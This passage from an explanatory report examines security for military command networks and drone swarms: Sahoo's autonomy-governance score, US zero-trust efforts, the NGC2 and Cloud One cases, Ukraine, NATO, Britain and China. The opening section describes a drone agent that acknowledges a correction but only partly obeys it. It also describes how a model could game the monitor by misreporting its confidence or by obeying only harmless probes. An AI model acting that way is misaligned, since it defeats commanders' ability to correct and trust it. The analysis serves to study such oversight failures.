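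Sahoo illustrates all this with eight drones watching a river crossing. At minute 23 an enemy feeds in false sensor data, three drones conclude that a valuable target is nearby, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. At minute 28 the commander tells the three to disregard the target. Two comply. The third acknowledges the order but moves only 40 percent of its sensor time elsewhere. The score falls to 0.58, which restricts all eight drones. The commander then resets the third drone's beliefs using trusted sources, and the score rises to 0.71 at minute 33 and 0.86 at minute 45.

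### Testing the score

Sahoo invented every number in this scenario, so it illustrates the framework but is not evidence that the framework works. The numbers are still worth checking because they show how the score would behave.

At minute 28 the six measures, in the order of the first table, are 0.91, 0.67, 0.58, 0.71, 0.80 and 1.0. The overall score is the lowest of these, 0.58, which measures the belief gap. The ignored correction scores 0.67, so the overall score would still have been 0.58 if the third drone had obeyed perfectly while its beliefs stayed the same. A minimum cannot capture the combined effect of the two failures, although Sahoo argues that it did. The correction score is also too high to trigger that measure's own alarm, which sounds below 0.6.

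Part of the trouble is that Sahoo scales compliance inconsistently. At minute 28, Sahoo divides the drone's 40 percent compliance by a target of 60 percent to get 0.67. At minute 0, Sahoo scores 92 percent compliance as 0.92, which implies a target of 100 percent. With that target, the ignored correction would score 0.40, determine the overall score and bring the drones to the edge of minimal autonomy. The swarm measure also stays at 1.0 while one of eight drones is disobeying, although by Sahoo's definition it should fall to 0.875.

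The budget causes a different problem, because an obedient agent lowers the score by doing its job. Once it has spent more than 40 percent of its budget, it enters restricted autonomy and the rest freezes, so the rule that it must stop and ask when the whole budget is gone would never apply. In the scenario, the score of 0.71 at minute 33 comes entirely from spending, after the commander has dealt with the disobedient drone. By minute 45 the score is 0.86, so at least 86 percent of the budget must remain, although the drones had already spent 29 percent. Only a top-up from the commander could explain this, and the scenario doesn't describe one.

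The time since the last update has a similar effect. If updates arrive every 15 minutes, the scale for stale information must be longer than 75 minutes to keep the score above 0.8 between them. On a shorter scale, healthy drones would drop out of normal operation before every update.

An enemy could also lower the score on purpose. In the scenario, false data that fooled three drones led to restrictions on eight. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance" and suggests hiding the thresholds and varying them at random. That makes the exact thresholds harder to find, but an enemy who can feed in false data may just lower the score further.

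The framework is weakest against a model that misreports. The belief gap depends on the confidence the agent states, so an agent that repeats the commander's opinion gets a perfect mark whatever it does next. Probes help, but they are harmless by design, and a capable model may obey them while ignoring important orders. The framework also requires agents to defer to the commander unless a built-in safety rule forbids it. If an enemy has captured the commander's terminal, an agent that rightly doubts a false order lowers the score, and a belief reset could then erase the doubt. Sahoo leaves that case to a higher level of command.

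Some of these faults are easy to repair. The system could respond to an ignored correction separately, restricting only the drone that ignored it. The irreversibility budget could have a separate display and a single limit, so that using it does not count as disobedience. The system could take its measurements from hardware outside the agent's control, such as the trusted chips in RoboRebound, which record what a robot's motors and radio did. The belief gap is harder to fix because no chip can record what a model believes.

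## How far have armed forces put these designs into practice?

Sahoo's framework exists only on paper, and researchers have tested many of the other designs only in simulation. Armed forces have put most of their effort into one part of the problem, checking who may use a network and what each user may do there. The United States has published the most about this work, and American reporters have uncovered several of its failures. The United States is therefore the easiest country to study, but the amount of information available doesn't show whether its networks are better or worse defended than others.

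### The American zero-trust programme

Congress started the programme with the defence act for fiscal 2022, which required the Pentagon to write a zero-trust strategy covering classified networks, infrastructure, weapon systems and operational technology, according to an audit by the DoD Inspector General (2025). Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment, such as a base's water pumps or power supply.

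The resulting *DoD Zero Trust Strategy* (Department of Defense, 2022) begins by acknowledging that adversaries were already inside the department's networks and often moved freely. It aimed to contain such intruders and scheduled the work for fiscal 2023 to 2027. Its only guidance on combat units is that planners must account for the effects of zero trust "in the tactical environment".

The Pentagon divided the work into 152 activities, such as listing every user or splitting a network into segments. It expects to complete 91 of them by fiscal 2027, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*. These 91 make up the "target level", the minimum the department considers necessary against known threats. The other 61 make up the "advanced level". Randy Resnick, a senior adviser in the Pentagon's zero-trust office, set out the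 timetable in December 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025).

| Systems | Target level | Due by the end of | Advanced level | Due by the end of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology | 91 activities | Fiscal 2027 (30 September 2027) | 61 activities | Fiscal 2032 |
| Operational technology | 84 activities | Fiscal 2030, notional | 21 activities | Fiscal 2033, notional |
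| Weapon systems | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |

The first deadline covers unclassified and secret networks. Resnick's 2025 slides for the Department of War (the Pentagon) label the operational-technology dates "notional", and Resnick warned that they might change.

The Department of War's November 2025 guidance, *Zero Trust for Operational Technology*, divides operational technology into two layers. The operational layer contains workstations, servers and firewalls. They resemble office computers, but many run old operating systems that staff cannot patch in the usual way without risking a breakdown. The process control layer contains the controllers, sensors, valves and motors that do the physical work.

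Office security rules can be dangerous in the second layer. Cutting off a suspicious laptop stops one person from working, but cutting off a water controller may leave the base without water. Resnick called this "a denial of service on yourself". The same problem arises when a network quarantines a drone that has only one autopilot computer.

Two provisions limit what a finished checklist would prove. An owner may drop an activity that doesn't fit a system if they record the reason, so two systems at the target level may have different protections. The guidance also warns that its controls may fail against an enemy who gains physical access. It relies on fences, locks and guards to prevent such access, but none of these protects Drone 7 while it lies in a field behind enemy lines.

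The guidance also does not cover weapons themselves. It covers the electricity supply to a missile launcher, for example, but not the launcher's targeting or firing systems. The department promised separate guidance for those.

### Two documents that seem to be missing

A revised strategy was supposed to extend zero trust to weapons, but its release was repeatedly delayed. In September 2025, Resnick expected it by December or January, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. By December, the estimate was March 2026.

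The Pentagon may not have published the revision by early December 2026. On 19 July, the Department of War's online library listed a "Zero Trust Strategy" without a version number, which could be the original or the revision. The library also listed the guidance for operational technology but none for weapon systems, and there was no public sign of any in the following months. The revision and the weapon systems guidance could each exist in a restricted form.

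In April 2026 the Pentagon joined four civilian agencies in publishing CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026). In December, defence leaders were trying to secure old hardware against cyberattack, as Bernstein (2026) reported in *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology*. But nearly five years after Congress asked for a strategy that covered weapons, the Pentagon had apparently not published the rules for them.

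Progress on ordinary networks is hard to judge because the Pentagon doesn't publish how many activities each service has finished. The best result is from Flank Speed, the US Navy's cloud for email and office software. Officials reported in 2024 that it had completed 151 of the 152 activities and that security teams had tested it with simulated attacks. An office cloud is about the easiest case, though, because its users have good connections and its operator can update everything centrally.

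Elsewhere some basic parts were still at an early stage. In November 2026, ten months before the first deadline, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) was looking for a company to build a prototype system for managing identities and credentials across the department. DISA described this as the "critical first layer" of its zero-trust design (Mitchell, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*, 2026). The Defense Logistics Agency was running a pilot on heating and cooling systems, and its research director said the pilot was going well (Federal News Network, *DLA bringing power of R&D to zero trust challenges*, 2026).

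### NGC2 and the September 2025 memo

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's project to connect soldiers, vehicles, sensors and commanders through one software platform. It resembles the example force, but at the scale of a division. In 2025 the Army gave Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, a $100 million contract for a prototype. Anduril's partners included Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir. Anduril said that eight weeks later it had a prototype working in a field test.

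On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official who assessed the prototype's security, wrote that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". The memo leaked, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' U.S. army memo* carries Reuters' account of the main findings:

- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever the user's clearance or duties.
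- The system kept no log of what users did.
- Applications from outside companies were running without an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 weaknesses that somebody still needed to assess.

The first two faults are worse together. In the example force, a treacherous crew member at station B could read the commander's plans and the positions of station A's drones, and nobody could later find out who had looked. Chiulli also warned that an enemy might gain lasting access undetected.

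The counts of weaknesses are less informative because scanning tools flag many pieces of code that no attacker can exploit. A count of 200 unassessed weaknesses might include two serious ones or fifty. Also, the memo assessed the design, and the published account does not describe a red team breaking in.

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that the company had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process that had helped the Army find and reduce weaknesses.

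All three replies could be true without contradicting the memo. Palantir answered only for its own product, while the memo covered the combined system. Anduril's claim is plausible, since engineers can add permissions and logs within weeks, but nobody has published a second assessment that confirms the repairs. Garciga's reply also has some force, because an Army official found these faults in a prototype before the Army had issued it widely, when such a review is most useful.

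### NGC2 in the field

By June 2026 the U.S. Army was moving NGC2 from prototype to delivery. The Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) announced that two divisions would share one data layer, the software that stores information and distributes it to the applications. Anduril leads work on the data layer, with Palantir and a smaller company, Raft. Anduril and Lockheed Martin each continue to lead the rollout of the whole system in one of the two divisions.

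A shared data layer makes it easier for the divisions to exchange information, and engineers have only one product to secure. It also creates a new common-mode failure, because one flaw could affect both divisions. The Army's announcement does not discuss this risk.

In July the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 in mock combat at Fort Irwin. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, based on a press visit, describes a platform with more than 40 applications from over 60 companies. Officials told reporters that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it, which would address one of Chiulli's main complaints. They also said that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning, but this is hard to believe because the prototype let every user see everything.

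Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel, a staff officer in the division, said monitoring software detected odd behavior in one application "during recent testing" and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an attacker had got in. Axios doesn't report where this happened or what the investigators found. Rangel's account shows that the Army has connected detection to an automatic response. The 2025 prototype lacked logs, so it could hardly have done this. An outsider would also need to know how many attacks the software missed and how many harmless applications it shut off to judge how well it works.

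Some soldiers at Fort Irwin temporarily lost access to parts of the platform because of connection problems. Others kept maps on whiteboards, a sensible fallback, because they were still learning to use their tablets.

An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. After commanders complained, the companies changed it so that soldiers log in once and security checks run in the background. Soldiers would probably have found ways around the old system. But an enemy who captures an unlocked tablet no longer has to enter a password, so protection after capture depends largely on the background checks, which the Army has not described.

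The public evidence on NGC2 varies a great deal in quality:

| Claim | Who made it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Users could open everything, with no log | The Army's own assessor | A written assessment of the prototype |
| One application had 25 high-severity flaws | The same assessor | A count, though the method is not public |
| The faults have been dealt with | Anduril | A company statement |
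| Crews fired 26 howitzer missions, much faster than crews with older equipment | Anduril | The company's description, with no timings for the two groups |
| A division fought through cyber and electromagnetic attacks in May 2026 | The Army | A press release without results |
| Software quarantined a suspicious application | One Army officer | An interview |
| Some soldiers lost access at Fort Irwin | Axios | Reporting from the visit, without numbers or durations |

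Only the first two rows are based on a security assessment, and both are unfavourable. NGC2 may no longer be insecure, because the assessment is more than a year old and the platform has changed since. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the division, called it "ready but not done". The Army has asked for $4 billion in fiscal 2027 to continue testing and building it, and a published red-team trial of the current version would cost very little by comparison.

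### The Cloud One breach

The US Air Force's main cloud platform, Cloud One, has a zero-trust design. In November 2026, three people told Reuters that hackers had broken into it (The Straits Times, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, 2026). The platform runs scores of applications on computers from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google's parent company. One application combines air-defence radar data from across North America, and another tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations.

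According to one source, the hackers used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the part of a cloud from which administrators set up, change and shut down everything else. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they stole anything. The Air Force declined to comment on specific systems, and the Pentagon has not officially confirmed the breach. But Bernstein (2026) reported in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* that a Pentagon technology official told reporters that colleagues were "actively working through their issues" and complained about leaked information. The complaint suggests that some kind of incident did occur.

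The two reports differ on when workers discovered the intrusion. Reuters' sources said it was in the previous month or so, during an upgrade, but Bernstein's article says it was "earlier this year", while contractors were patching a flaw. Neither report dates the break-in itself, so the public doesn't know how long the hackers went unnoticed.

The response also caused problems. Administrators paused the transfer of more applications to Cloud One, and some users lost their administrator rights. Updates to applications already on the platform were blocked just as software companies were disclosing serious new flaws. Revoking access may have been the right decision, but it left other software open to attack for longer.

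Bernstein reported that John Kindervag, who coined the term "zero trust", blames any failure of a zero-trust system on a faulty policy, though Kindervag did not refer specifically to Cloud One. Some failures do have this cause, such as when an administrator gives an account far more permissions than it needs. As a general rule, though, the claim makes zero trust impossible to refute, because every breach counts as proof that somebody applied it badly. A flaw in the software that enforces the policy can let an intruder through even when the policy is perfect.

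If the source is right about the control plane, the hackers reached something like the commander's terminal in NC2S, the Portuguese command system. Rules that stop one application from reaching another do little to stop someone who can change them. The Cloud One case is therefore good evidence that the systems that manage a network's zones need the strongest protection, though it is poor evidence against dividing a network into small zones. It also discredits the 2023 claim by the platform's managers of a "100% success rate" against a very large number of attempted break-ins, since the managers could only have counted the attempts they had noticed.

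### Stanton on commanders' data and operators' training

Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who runs DISA, has to decide how much risk one commander may create for everybody else. In wartime, he is willing to let a corps commander, who leads several divisions, use data from an unchecked source inside the corps, but he will not let this "dirty data" flow unchecked into SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret information. Harper reported that Stanton described a design at a conference in November 2026 in which data leaving the corps must first pass through a security device at the boundary.

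This suits a network with untrustworthy nodes. In the example force, station B could accept pictures from a civilian's drone if the crew needed them urgently, while the boundary kept malicious files on the drone from reaching the command post. The boundary would not stop a false report, so each report should also include its source, so that the commander could look for a second one.

Stanton was equally worried about the people who run such a network. They have to configure firewalls, enforcement points and the small zones between them, often while units are moving. Stanton called this "non-trivial", and thought that expecting a headquarters to make such a system work without training was "a dream". DISA is building the training alongside the technology. Stanton also wants the services to standardise their networks first, because an automatic change that is harmless on one could break something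 on another.

These are an official's plans, and there are no public figures on how many trained operators the Pentagon has or needs. But Stanton's account fits the other evidence. At Fort Irwin some soldiers were still learning to use the tablets, and configuring the network behind them is harder.

### Ukraine

Ukraine's armed forces have less time to write policy, and Russia attacks their networks every day. Their main command software is Delta, which puts reports from drones, sensors and people on a shared digital map. Volunteers from the group Aerorozvidka began developing it years before the full-scale invasion. In February 2023 the government allowed the military to host parts of Delta on cloud servers outside Ukraine, out of reach of Russian missiles. By August 2025 the defence ministry had introduced it at all levels of the armed forces.

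Russian attackers have targeted Delta's users. In December 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency response team warned of messages telling users to update their Delta certificates. The messages came from the hijacked email account of a defence ministry employee, and the supposed update installed programs that stole documents and browser data. The attackers exploited a good security habit, because users who expect certificates to expire are more likely to install a new one when a colleague sends it.

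In August 2023 Ukraine's security service reported that hackers from Russian military intelligence had tried to use tablets captured on the battlefield to enter the networks that troops use to share combat data. It said it had stopped them. The service is an interested party, but cyber agencies from Britain, the United States and three allies analysed the malware and confirmed that it targeted Ukrainian soldiers' Android devices. The malware searched for files from military applications, scanned the surrounding network and gave its operators remote access. The agencies rated its sophistication as low to medium and noted that its makers had done little to hide it.

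Google's security researchers described a simpler trick in February 2025. The messaging program Signal lets an account's owner link a second device, which then receives copies of new messages. Russian hackers had helped their country's front-line troops link the accounts on captured phones to Russian-controlled equipment, which could keep receiving messages from the owner's unit long after the capture. Encryption didn't prevent this, because the extra device had been properly linked. The unit could stop the leak by removing the account from its groups, but only if someone knew the phone was lost.

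These cases show that capture and stolen logins are ordinary methods of war, as Rebolo and colleagues assumed when they designed NC2S. They are not enough to judge how well Ukraine's defences perform overall. Designers would most like to know how many accounts Russia has taken over and how quickly administrators cancel a lost tablet's access, but Ukraine has good reason not to publish those numbers.

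### How NATO countries admit one another's nodes

The Pentagon's 2022 strategy calls interoperability with coalition networks critical. NATO learned this in Afghanistan, where troops from different countries worked together but on separate national networks. In 2010 the countries began to join these networks into the Afghanistan Mission Network. Its successor, Federated Mission Networking, is a set of shared standards and procedures that lets NATO members and partners prepare before a crisis. A country can bring its own network, or it can extend or have its staff use accounts on another country's network.

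Suppose an ally wants to add its own station C and six drones to the example force. In outline, the process works like this:

1. The ally builds its systems to the current shared specification and tests them with other countries' equipment, for example at CWIX, NATO's annual interoperability exercise in Poland.
2. The country or headquarters leading the mission issues joining instructions, which set out the services, addresses and security rules.
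3. The two countries arrange to accept each other's certificates, so that station A can check a signature from station C.
4. Each country decides what the other's users may see. NATO standards define a security label that can be attached to a file or message, and gateways use the label to decide what may cross.

The third step depends heavily on trusting the ally's certificate authority. Station A can confirm that the authority vouches for station C, but not that it vetted the crew properly or that no enemy has broken into it. An intruder could create any number of false allied users. The fourth step limits the damage to whatever the host has agreed to share with that ally.

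If the host suspects the authority, it can reject every certificate from that country. This would cut off the honest allied crews along with the false ones, possibly in the middle of a battle, and their government would want an explanation. Cancelling one certificate is much milder, but the ally must admit the problem and issue the notice quickly.

Interoperability tests mainly show whether systems can exchange data, so a hacked station can pass them as easily as a sound one. Attestation could help if allies agreed on a list of approved software, but a government may not want to tell its partners exactly what software its weapons run. NATO publishes little about how it handles this problem, or about any case where it has expelled an ally's node.

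Ukraine, which is not a NATO member, has been through part of this process. At CWIX in 2024, its engineers connected Delta to Topaz, Poland's artillery control system.

Britain, Australia and the United States have gone further in small trials. In April 2023 they flew a mixed group of drones over a British training area, exchanged AI models between countries and retrained them in flight. An ally's model may contain hidden faults that a certificate would not reveal. Later that year, in Australia, the three countries tested robotic vehicles against jamming, lasers and attacks on their navigation. This was close to the trial that designers of such networks need, but the governments described it without releasing failure rates.

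### Britain

Britain relies less on a numbered list of activities. In its 2022 cyber resilience strategy, the defence ministry aimed to harden critical functions significantly by 2026 and to make every defence organisation resilient to known weaknesses and methods of attack by 2030. In 2023 the ministry began to replace one-off security accreditation with Secure by Design, which makes the team responsible for a system manage its cyber risk throughout its life. This should suit software that changes every week, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a team is managing the risk well.

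In its June 2025 defence review, the British government promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons, at a cost of about £1 billion. The British Army used an early part of it, the Asgard system, in an exercise in Estonia that year. Official accounts have emphasised how quickly Asgard finds and strikes targets. No British equivalent of the NGC2 memo has become public, but this does not show that Asgard had fewer faults at the same stage.

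In the best-known recent breach, in 2024, hackers got into a contractor's payroll system that held details of up to 272,000 serving and former personnel. Ministers told Parliament that the system was completely separate from the ministry's core network. If so, segmentation limited the damage, but it did not protect the bank details in the payroll system.

### China

China's published doctrine treats the enemy's network as a main target. A 2018 RAND study of Chinese military writings, by Jeffrey Engstrom, describes a theory in which war is a contest between opposing "systems" and each side tries to paralyse the other by attacking its information flows and most important nodes. An army that plans such attacks presumably expects to face them too. In April 2024 China reorganised its military and created the Information Support Force, whose work includes building and defending the networks that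 connect the other services.

Chinese authors are also frank about weaknesses. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government admitted that its forces still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. In 2024, Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington. The writers worried about poor data, inadequate networks, and AI systems that an enemy could deceive or hack. Some may have exaggerated the problems to win funding, as authors do elsewhere, and many of the articles were several years old.

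None of this shows what China has installed. China published a national standard for zero-trust architecture in 2024, but the standard is general, and there is no public list of the military networks that follow it. China has no body like the GAO that publishes critical reviews of its weapons, and a leaked security memo about a Chinese command system would be highly unusual.

Even less is known about how China would admit another country's nodes. Chinese state media reported that Russian troops used a specially built joint command system during an exercise in Ningxia in 2021. A separate system is a cautious approach because visiting troops never need to enter the host's own network. But a scripted exercise with a friendly country is little evidence of how either army would treat a captured terminal.
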